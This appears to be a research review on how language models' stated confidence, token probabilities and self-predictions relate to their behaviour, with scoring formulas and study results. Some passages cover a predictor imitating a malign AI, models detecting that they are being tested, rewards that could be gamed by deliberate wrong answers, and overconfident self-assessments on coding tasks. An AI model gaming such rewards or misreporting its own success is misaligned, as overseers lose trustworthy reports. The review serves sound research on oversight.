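# What AI models' predictions about themselves and the world reveal about their behaviour

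## What it means to treat a model's predictions as data

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Companies train these models further to act as assistants. People ask an assistant how sure it is of an answer, whether it will manage a task, what it would do under other instructions, whether someone is testing it, and who will win an election. Earlier software could not usefully answer such questions. The assistant's replies are predictions, and researchers have begun to treat them as data about the model. They obtain predictions under controlled conditions, observe the outcomes, and score the predictions against them.

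Anyone who releases a model wants to know how it will act, but tests cover only a small part of the situations it will be used in. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes "prediction evaluations" to check how well a developer knows this. The developer sees the results of some tests and forecasts the results of others that it has not run, and a judge grades the forecast. A developer who scores near 50% on yes-or-no questions probably does not understand how its results generalise. Chan concedes that simply running more tests may be easier. The model itself can also be the forecaster, but it is less clear what this adds. Its forecast may carry information about that particular model, or it may be what any well-read observer would say about AI systems.

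### From next-token predictor to assistant

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the process. For any input, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training it predicts each next token in passages of internet text, and it incurs a larger penalty the lower the probability it gave the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to reduce the penalty. To write, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher".

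This stage produces a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant by finetuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a capable base model is plausibly a predictor of the world as seen through a camera. The camera is the whole process that produced the training text, in which people write about some of what happens and a scraper collects and filters the pages. To predict the next line of a news story well, the model needs some representation of the events behind it. The model conditions on its prompt, continuing it as text would continue in a world where that prompt had appeared. It predicts what the camera shows, which can differ from what is true. For example, if a thief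 takes a diamond from a vault and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, a perfect predictor of the footage still predicts a diamond.

Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether this picture still holds after RLHF, and they listed the question among the open problems near the end of their paper. Much of the research on models' predictions goes back to that list, which also includes the questions of when language models predict other AI systems and when they predict themselves. They worried that a good predictor might continue a prompt as another AI would, possibly a malign one, without anyone noticing. They suggested simple experiments. One was to ask a model what a language model would say, what it would say itself, and what a future superintelligent AI would say, and compare the answers. Another was to show it expert and amateur work and see which it attributes to a machine.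 Others would test whether it recognises its own text, whether it can tell training or evaluation from ordinary use, and whether it responds to a future date in the prompt with a forecast or with fiction.

### Why a token probability is not yet a belief

Since a language model consists of probabilities from end to end, it is tempting to read its beliefs straight off them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) states the obstacle briefly: the probabilities concern the next token, "not the strength of belief". Keeling and Street try several repairs and reject each. Take the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the probability of the token "Yes". "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm the same thing, so one should add them in. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so one should divide by the total for affirmations and denials:

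$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{affirming tokens})}{P(\text{affirming tokens}) + P(\text{denying tokens})}$$

This leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question, and no evident rule combines 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". A reworded question with the same meaning shifts all the numbers. So does the temperature $T$, a setting the user controls. The model gives each token $k$ a raw score $x_k$ and converts it to a probability by

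$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates probability on the most likely option and a high $T$ spreads it out, but changing $T$ doesn't change what the model has learned. Keeling and Street accept that the value used in training, typically $T=1$, is a defensible choice, but they see no positive reason to treat the resulting frequencies as degrees of belief.

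These arguments don't rule out informative token probabilities, and in base models they are informative. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to each question, used a second model to group them by meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models gave short or one-sentence answers, this confidence matched their accuracy well. The proposed explanation is that training removes mismatches between the two. If a model puts 70% on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time, shifting probability away from that meaning would lower its training loss. Training should therefore have made that shift already, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to end at each meaning. Long reasoning before the answer makes this harder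 to predict, and reinforcement learning has a different objective. Calibration broke down in both cases, so token probabilities are more trustworthy in base models than in the assistants most people use.

### Four forms of elicitation and three targets

Elicitation is the procedure for getting a prediction from a model, including the wording, the answer format and the information supplied. It takes four main forms.

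A researcher with access to a model's output layer can read token probabilities directly. In one variant, P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of "True". A researcher without that access can estimate much the same quantity by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its answer. It is popular because researchers need only a chat window to collect it. But the number is sampled text, so it may differ when the researcher asks again.

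A model's choices and bets can be used to infer a probability it hasn't stated. Suppose a bet gains $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it does not. An agent that cares only about expected points accepts when its probability $p$ satisfies $pr > 1-p$, or $p > 1/(r+1)$. Accepting at $r=2$ therefore implies a probability above 33%, and refusing at $r=4$ implies one below 20%. The size of a bet can also indicate confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models bet fictional coins at even odds on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of up to 1,000 coins won 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more won. The study was a pilot with nine runs per condition, and the size of a bet at even odds suggests only which bets a model is more confident in, not the probability it assigns to each.

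The remaining form of prediction is read from the model's internal activations instead of its output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate some quantity from those activations, such as the chance that an answer is right. This requires access to the activations and a set of labelled examples, and the probe's estimates may come partly from the labels.

A prediction in any of these forms can be about the model's own correctness, its own behaviour or the world. Researchers check predictions about correctness against an answer key. To check predictions about behaviour, they run the model in the situation described, often many times, since the same prompt can lead to different actions. For world events, they wait for the outcome or use questions whose answers postdate the training data. Whether the model is being tested counts as a question about the world, although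 it concerns the model's own situation. For the first two targets, self-prediction means a model's forecast of its own answer, success or rate of some behaviour, scored against what it then does.

### Scoring a set of predictions

A good set of probabilities has two separate virtues. Calibration is agreement with frequencies: of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is ranking: what happens received higher probabilities than what did not. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, set out the usual measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of predictions $n_b$:

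$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

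Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of ten events, and six happen. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.2^2 + 0.4 \times 0.8^2 = 0.28$. If it had assigned 60% to each event, it would have been perfectly calibrated and its score would have improved to $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$, but its predictions still wouldn't have distinguished the six events that happened from the four that didn't. A forecaster that assigns 90% to those six and 10% to the other four is slightly underconfident but far more useful.

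| Forecast on the ten questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six that come true, 10% on the other four | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The uninformative forecaster ranks first if we compare forecasters only by expected calibration error (ECE). So calling a model "well calibrated" means little unless we also know how much its predictions vary with the outcomes.

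The Brier score has a further property that makes it suitable for eliciting beliefs. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability $p$ and report $q$. The score it expects is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term vanishes only at $q=p$, so an honest report gives the best expected score. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely does better by exaggerating, because they expect an error of 0.48 from reporting 60% and only 0.40 from reporting 100%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the correct forecast, and strictly proper if every incorrect report has a worse one.

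This guarantee holds only if the forecaster aims to score well and the forecast does not affect the outcome. Economists can pay human subjects to meet the first condition, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is hard to justify assuming a language model has a particular utility function, and that a simulated payment is hardly credible. Training can create or remove the incentive to score well. Sarfati and colleagues note that developers often train reasoning models on a reward for right answers alone, which penalizes a confident wrong answer no more than a cautious one, so calibration can worsen while accuracy improves. Adding a Brier term to the reward corrects the incentive. On the second condition, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*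 that when a prediction can influence events, the report with the best expected score generally differs from the forecaster's belief, which matters for self-fulfilling predictions.

### The forms do not measure the same thing

The evidence is against treating the four forms as noisy measurements of the same quantity, at least for stated confidence and token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports, from an analysis of internal activations, that token probabilities do not explain stated confidence. It is also not settled which of the two is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews comparisons that reached opposite conclusions and shows that the ranking can reverse with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

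Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and then separately rated its confidence. It did not yet know that it would later choose between committing the answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well stated confidence and token probabilities predicted this choice and the correctness of the answer, using four models without extended reasoning and two question sets. Calibrated token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale. Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

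A model that abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold would produce this pattern even if that confidence were purely an estimate of truth. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. This suggests that stated confidence is closer to a willingness to commit to an answer than to an estimate of its truth. That makes it more useful for predicting what the model will do next than for deciding whether to trust the answer.

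### Two routes from a prediction to behaviour

An observer can use a model's predictions to forecast its behaviour in two ways. On the self-report route, the model predicts what it would do, and the observer takes that prediction as the forecast. On the belief route, the observer learns the model's beliefs about its situation and infers from them what it would do.

Taking a model's self-report as evidence of how it will behave requires three assumptions. First, the model must have information about its own conduct. This may be general knowledge of how AI assistants act, which an outsider could also have, or it may be privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and behavioural record lacks. Second, the report must convey that information, but finetuning can teach a model to describe itself agreeably without changing what it does. Third, the process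 that produces the answer must resemble the process that later produces the behaviour. Answering a short hypothetical question in a chat window is very different from working in the third hour of a programming job with tools and a long history.

The belief route does not require a model to have self-knowledge, because an observer can infer its likely behaviour from what it reports about the world, such as that a patient is probably ill. Yamin and colleagues formalise two of the premises this inference needs. First, the reported belief must be a sufficient summary, so that once one knows it, the model's action gives no further information about the true state of the world. Second, the belief must guide action, so that choices shift systematically as the belief shifts. Both premises can be tested without assuming anything about the model's goals. In four sets of medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues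 asked models for a probability of disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. They then checked whether the decision helped to predict the true diagnosis beyond what the stated probability already gave. The decisions did add information that the reports left out, though only a little in the strongest models.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence causes action and does not merely accompany it. They changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by adding a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence trials. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

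There remains a premise that neither test supplies. To get from belief to action the observer must also know what the model is trying to achieve, or at least where its threshold for acting lies. A model that gives 90% to being under test might behave better than usual, or worse, or exactly as it always does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, handled this by learning the thresholds from other cases. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Each case came with sixteen prompts, three asking for a probability judgement and thirteen for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single hidden number $z$ per case, the presumed degree of belief, with the chance of acting tied to it by

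$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \ln\bigl(z/(1-z)\bigr)$ and the threshold is the value of $z$ at which acting becomes as likely as not. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability judgements predicted decisions, and the reverse, with a ranking accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on the scale of AUROC. One plain question about the probability recovered over 90% of that performance in the best models.

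Weaker models did worse. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision as an explicit probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet, with payoffs that should lead to identical choices. The weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. If a model's threshold changes with the wording, its action can't be predicted from its belief and the payoffs alone.

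The belief a model reports also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model had written. An observer who elicits a belief in one conversation to predict an action in another therefore loses some information, and the same presumably holds for a model's reports of what it would do. All these decisions were single steps with a yes-or-no unknown, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work.

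## Models asked whether they will get an answer or a task right

Predictions about correctness are the easiest self-predictions to check, because an answer key or a set of software tests can show whether the model succeeded. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work. It tested whether base models built by Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, could judge their own answers and predict which questions they would get right.

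### P(True) and P(IK)

The first tests used multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to give a letter, the largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. To use that option correctly, the model has to judge each of the other options on its own merits instead of just comparing them.

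P(True) measures how likely a model judges its own answer to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer at temperature 1, then showed it to the model as a "proposed answer" with the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, short Python programs and supplying the last word of a passage.

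Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated, but improved its ranking of right answers above wrong ones less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to classify, so a model's own mistakes seem to be among the harder ones for it to catch.

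P(True) still concerns the world, since whether an answer is true doesn't depend on who proposed it. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to estimate it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know" to the training set, so the correct prediction for that question was two-thirds. They then attached a small output layer to the model and finetuned both to predict the label from the question alone.

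On new trivia questions the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated. On other tasks the results were mixed:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on the first four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
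| School mathematics | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Ranking carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. On the last-word task, the model trained only on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. On school mathematics, which was new to the model in both columns, broader training improved the ranking but shifted the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

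P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

A model trained in this way might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia questions that only one of two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, answered correctly. The models had the same design but different training text. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right (46% against 41% for A, and 48% against 41% for B). So P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but gaps of five and seven points are small for questions chosen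 because the two models differed on them. The models' training texts overlapped, which may have reduced the gaps.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's successes. This is close to a direct test of privileged access, because both predictors learn from the same labels and only their internals differ. Model B predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, while model A predicted B's with an AUROC of 0.846. The two models predicted A's successes equally well. Kadavath and colleagues called these results mixed but encouraging, which seems fair.

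### What later training does to confidence

The RLHF versions of Anthropic's base models looked badly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning moves probability towards whatever earns the most reward, so a mild preference for one answer can become near-certainty. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three evaluations. On a question with two options, that setting turns a probability of 99% into 86%. Since the same setting worked for all three, RLHF had probably exaggerated the models' preferences without otherwise distorting them. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not fix.

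Developers later built reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and often rewarded them only for right answers. This encourages guessing, because if a right answer earns 1 point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba. They trained it on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

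The ECE seems to have fallen only because the model gave more right answers. The Brier score was 0.37, the same as the ECE, and the AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would get exactly these scores. On six other sets of questions, the training barely changed accuracy, but the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This is better evidence that the training harmed calibration, although the base model was already poorly calibrated.

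The model still contained information about which of its answers were right. On the training task, the average probability of the tokens in its answer ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while its written confidence ranked them no better than chance.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence counts. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

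$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p$ minus the expected Brier score, $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which leaves

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

An honest report is still best, and it earns $p^2$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it can give an answer with a 60% chance of being right, another with a 30% chance, or one that is certainly wrong:

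| Answer and stated confidence | Reward for correctness only | Brier term only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% answer, states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 60% answer, states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| 30% answer, states 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Certainly wrong answer, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward for correctness is the same whether a model honestly reports 60% confidence or falsely reports 100%. The Brier term alone is worse, because a model can get the best score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues point to this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Adding the two terms together removes both problems.

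Another proper scoring rule could replace the Brier score only if it were bounded, so that the penalty for uncertainty could never outweigh the reward for being right. With a logarithmic penalty, which is unbounded, the honest 60% answer would earn about $0.60-0.67=-0.07$, less than the zero for the deliberately wrong one.

The new reward barely reduced accuracy on the training task (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward) and lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six other question sets, the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary reward, and the AUROC was 0.68 instead of 0.50. When used for training on mathematics, the new reward also lowered the ECE, from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere.

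Most of the gain came from the incentive. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict when the first would be right. This second model did nearly as well on the training task as the model trained with the incentive (ECE of 0.07), but it ranked answers less well on unfamiliar questions (AUROC of 0.58). One explanation they suggest is that a model judging its own answer can draw on the representations it used to produce that answer. That would be a form of privileged access, but the comparison can't establish it because the two predictors were also trained differently.

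On unfamiliar questions, the model's ECE of 0.21 was still high, and its stated confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The experiments also used only one small model.

### The Delegate Game

A model trained on human writing can convincingly describe its own uncertainty without checking how uncertain it is. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore scored models on their behaviour rather than on what they wrote about themselves. The approach comes from animal psychology, where experimenters let an animal skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would have failed.

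In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, and the aim is to maximise the team's number of right answers. Ackerman tested 17 models released since early 2024 by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first took a baseline test of 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The game prompt then opened with a record of 50 questions, which listed the model's answers without marking them right or wrong and showed whether the simulated teammate had got each question right.

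A model that can use its own confidence should answer the questions it got right at baseline and delegate the rest. A model that delegates whatever looks difficult would also score fairly well, so Ackerman controlled for subject, question length, the proportion of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. These controls account for much of what a well-read observer could predict from the question alone.

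After these controls, the correlation between being right at baseline and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Many models showed a statistically significant effect on some question sets, but few showed one on all four. Newer models generally did better. Being right is only a rough measure of confidence, so Ackerman also measured how widely each model had spread its token probabilities over the options at baseline. This spread correlated more strongly with the decision to delegate, reaching nearly 0.5 in the best model. The models' choices seem to reflect some uncertainty of their own, beyond the difficulty that the controls capture.

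Surface cues often mattered as much or more, and the models frequently misread them. For nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, the models delegated more where they did better, or less where they did worse. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this ability to make its team more accurate than the better of the two members alone, by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones. A model can have a useful confidence signal and still delegate too often or too rarely. Some models, particularly OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same research, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash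 delegated too much and that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little.

### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can use knowledge of what it would have answered. The prompt repeats a question from the baseline test with the model's earlier answer blanked out. It states that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. The model can do this reliably only if it works out its earlier answer.

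Models sometimes change an answer just because the wording around the question has changed. To control for this, Ackerman told them that their response had been lost in transmission and asked them to choose again. The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers from the control to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changed 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, it would score $(60-20)/(100-20)=0.5$. The best models scored about 0.5, and many recent ones scored above zero.

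A model could change its answer without first predicting it, by picking at random, picking something implausible, or answering more erratically. Random picking would leave accuracy at chance on questions the model had previously got wrong, but every model that changed its answers more in the game scored above chance on those questions. A model that had identified and rejected its first choice should tend to move to its second. According to the interim report, GPT-4o did so in 44% of its changes on science questions and 73% on factual ones, against about a third by chance. Erratic answering would spread token probabilities more widely, and this did happen in some models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the tests on both multiple-choice sets.

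Models might produce these results without any knowledge of themselves. When told that its answer was wrong, a model could rule out the most tempting option and choose the next best, as could a reader who knew nothing about the model. It would help to compare cases in which the model is told that its own answer was wrong with cases in which it is told that another model's was. Ackerman also found that models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. If they were simulating their earlier responses, one would expect them to change confident answers more often, because those are the easiest to predict and avoid.

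In the version of *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Ackerman (2026) reports on the same 17 models and describes their metacognitive abilities as weak and inconsistent across question sets. Ackerman acknowledges that the controls can't remove every surface cue, and that models may have picked up facts about their own abilities during later training. A model could apply such facts without using any internal signal.

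### Predicted success on coding tasks

People increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor and a command line. A wrong prediction of success then does more harm than a wrong answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with 1,140 single-step Python tasks. Before each task, they warned the model that failing after predicting success would be very costly, and asked it for the probability that it would solve the task in one attempt. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily with general capability among the Claude models, but not among the GPT and Llama models.

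Barkan and colleagues then gave the models a chance to learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each of which paid a dollar for working code and cost a dollar for code that failed. The model stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of each contract it accepted. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

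With experience, some models earned more, mainly by declining more contracts; they improved little at telling which ones were feasible. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reduced its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed around zero. Even after nine contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Because the stakes were even, accepting any contract with a chance of success above 50% would have maximized expected profit. The models required a higher probability than that, which partly made up for their inflated estimates. Their decisions followed their stated probabilities closely enough that an observer could have used those probabilities to predict the decisions.

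This experiment can't show whether a model knows anything particular about itself. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model could have judged them just as well from a general sense of which programming tasks are hard.

For multi-step work, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Ten models estimated their chance of success after each tool call, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success at the end than after the first step. The Sonnet models'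 ranking improved at first because they quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve. That improvement disappeared as their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they were failing too. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent running on the same model made each estimate. Before the work, it could read the code but not run it. During the work, it reviewed the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it inspected the finished code change, or patch. In a variant of the last condition, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving a probability.

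| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

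The estimates made before and after the work are far too high, and they distinguish poorly between successes and failures. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and from 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Seeing the finished patch didn't help and may have hurt. All three models distinguished successes from failures better before the work than after it, though with only 100 tasks, no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from what made the task hard.

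An observer with a record of a model's past results would predict its success better from its average success rate than from these estimates as they stand. Someone who knew only GPT-5.2-Codex's overall success rate and predicted 35% for every task would have a Brier score of $0.35\times0.65\approx0.23$. The model's own estimates scored worse, at 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it. The other two models' estimates also scored worse than their averages would have, with the largest gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

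Asking for bugs gave better calibration than any other prompting method. In GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates by the same amount for good and bad patches, so it added no information about which patches would fail. In the other two models, it lowered them more for bad patches, but again the differences could be due to chance.

The falling confidence in the middle rows of the table seems to contradict Barkan and colleagues, whose Claude models grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks. In Barkan's experiment, the agent doing the work estimated its own success within the same conversation, whereas in Kaddour's, a fresh copy of the model read over the work with instructions to look for signs of confusion. Neither study separates the effects of these differences. The falling confidence was hardly more useful than the rising confidence, because it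 fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and slightly more in successful ones for Claude Opus 4.5.

It is unclear whether overconfidence declines as models improve. The best sign of a decline is that overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models Barkan tested on single-step tasks. But the three models Kaddour tested show no clear pattern, and neither study covers the models released later in 2026.

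Kaddour and colleagues also had two of the models judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. A general bias towards one's own work therefore can't explain the overconfidence. Gemini distinguished correct from incorrect patches about equally well in its own work and GPT's, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.55. GPT did better on its own patches than on Gemini's, at 0.55 against 0.39, but 25 tasks are too few to tell whether it had any special insight into its own work.

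## Models trained to predict their own answers

A model's predictions of its own success can be based only on how difficult the task is. To reduce this problem, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked about answers on which models tend to differ. They finetuned one model to predict features of its own answers, and finetuned a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same record of its behaviour. They then compared how well the two models predicted the first model's answers to new questions. If the first model does better, it may have information about itself that isn't in that record.

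Binder and colleagues call this introspection. They count a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't count, because any capable model can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" doesn't count, because the model's finetuning data or prompt probably contains it. The 2024 version of the paper adds a borderline case, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the model received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could reach the same conclusion from that feedback. If it received none, the fact could be introspective. The definition excludes some sources of knowledge but doesn't specify how a model obtains introspective knowledge.

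### From a hypothetical question to a score

One question was "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". Several countries would fit. The model answered "Togo" at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. The researchers recorded a property of that answer, in this case its second character, "o".

In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it received the same question. If it replied "o", the prediction was correct.

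Asking for a property of the answer stops the model from just answering the quoted question. Binder and colleagues also ruled out a chain of thought, because the model could then write "Togo" and pick out the letter. Without one, it had to work out both the answer and the property before it wrote anything.

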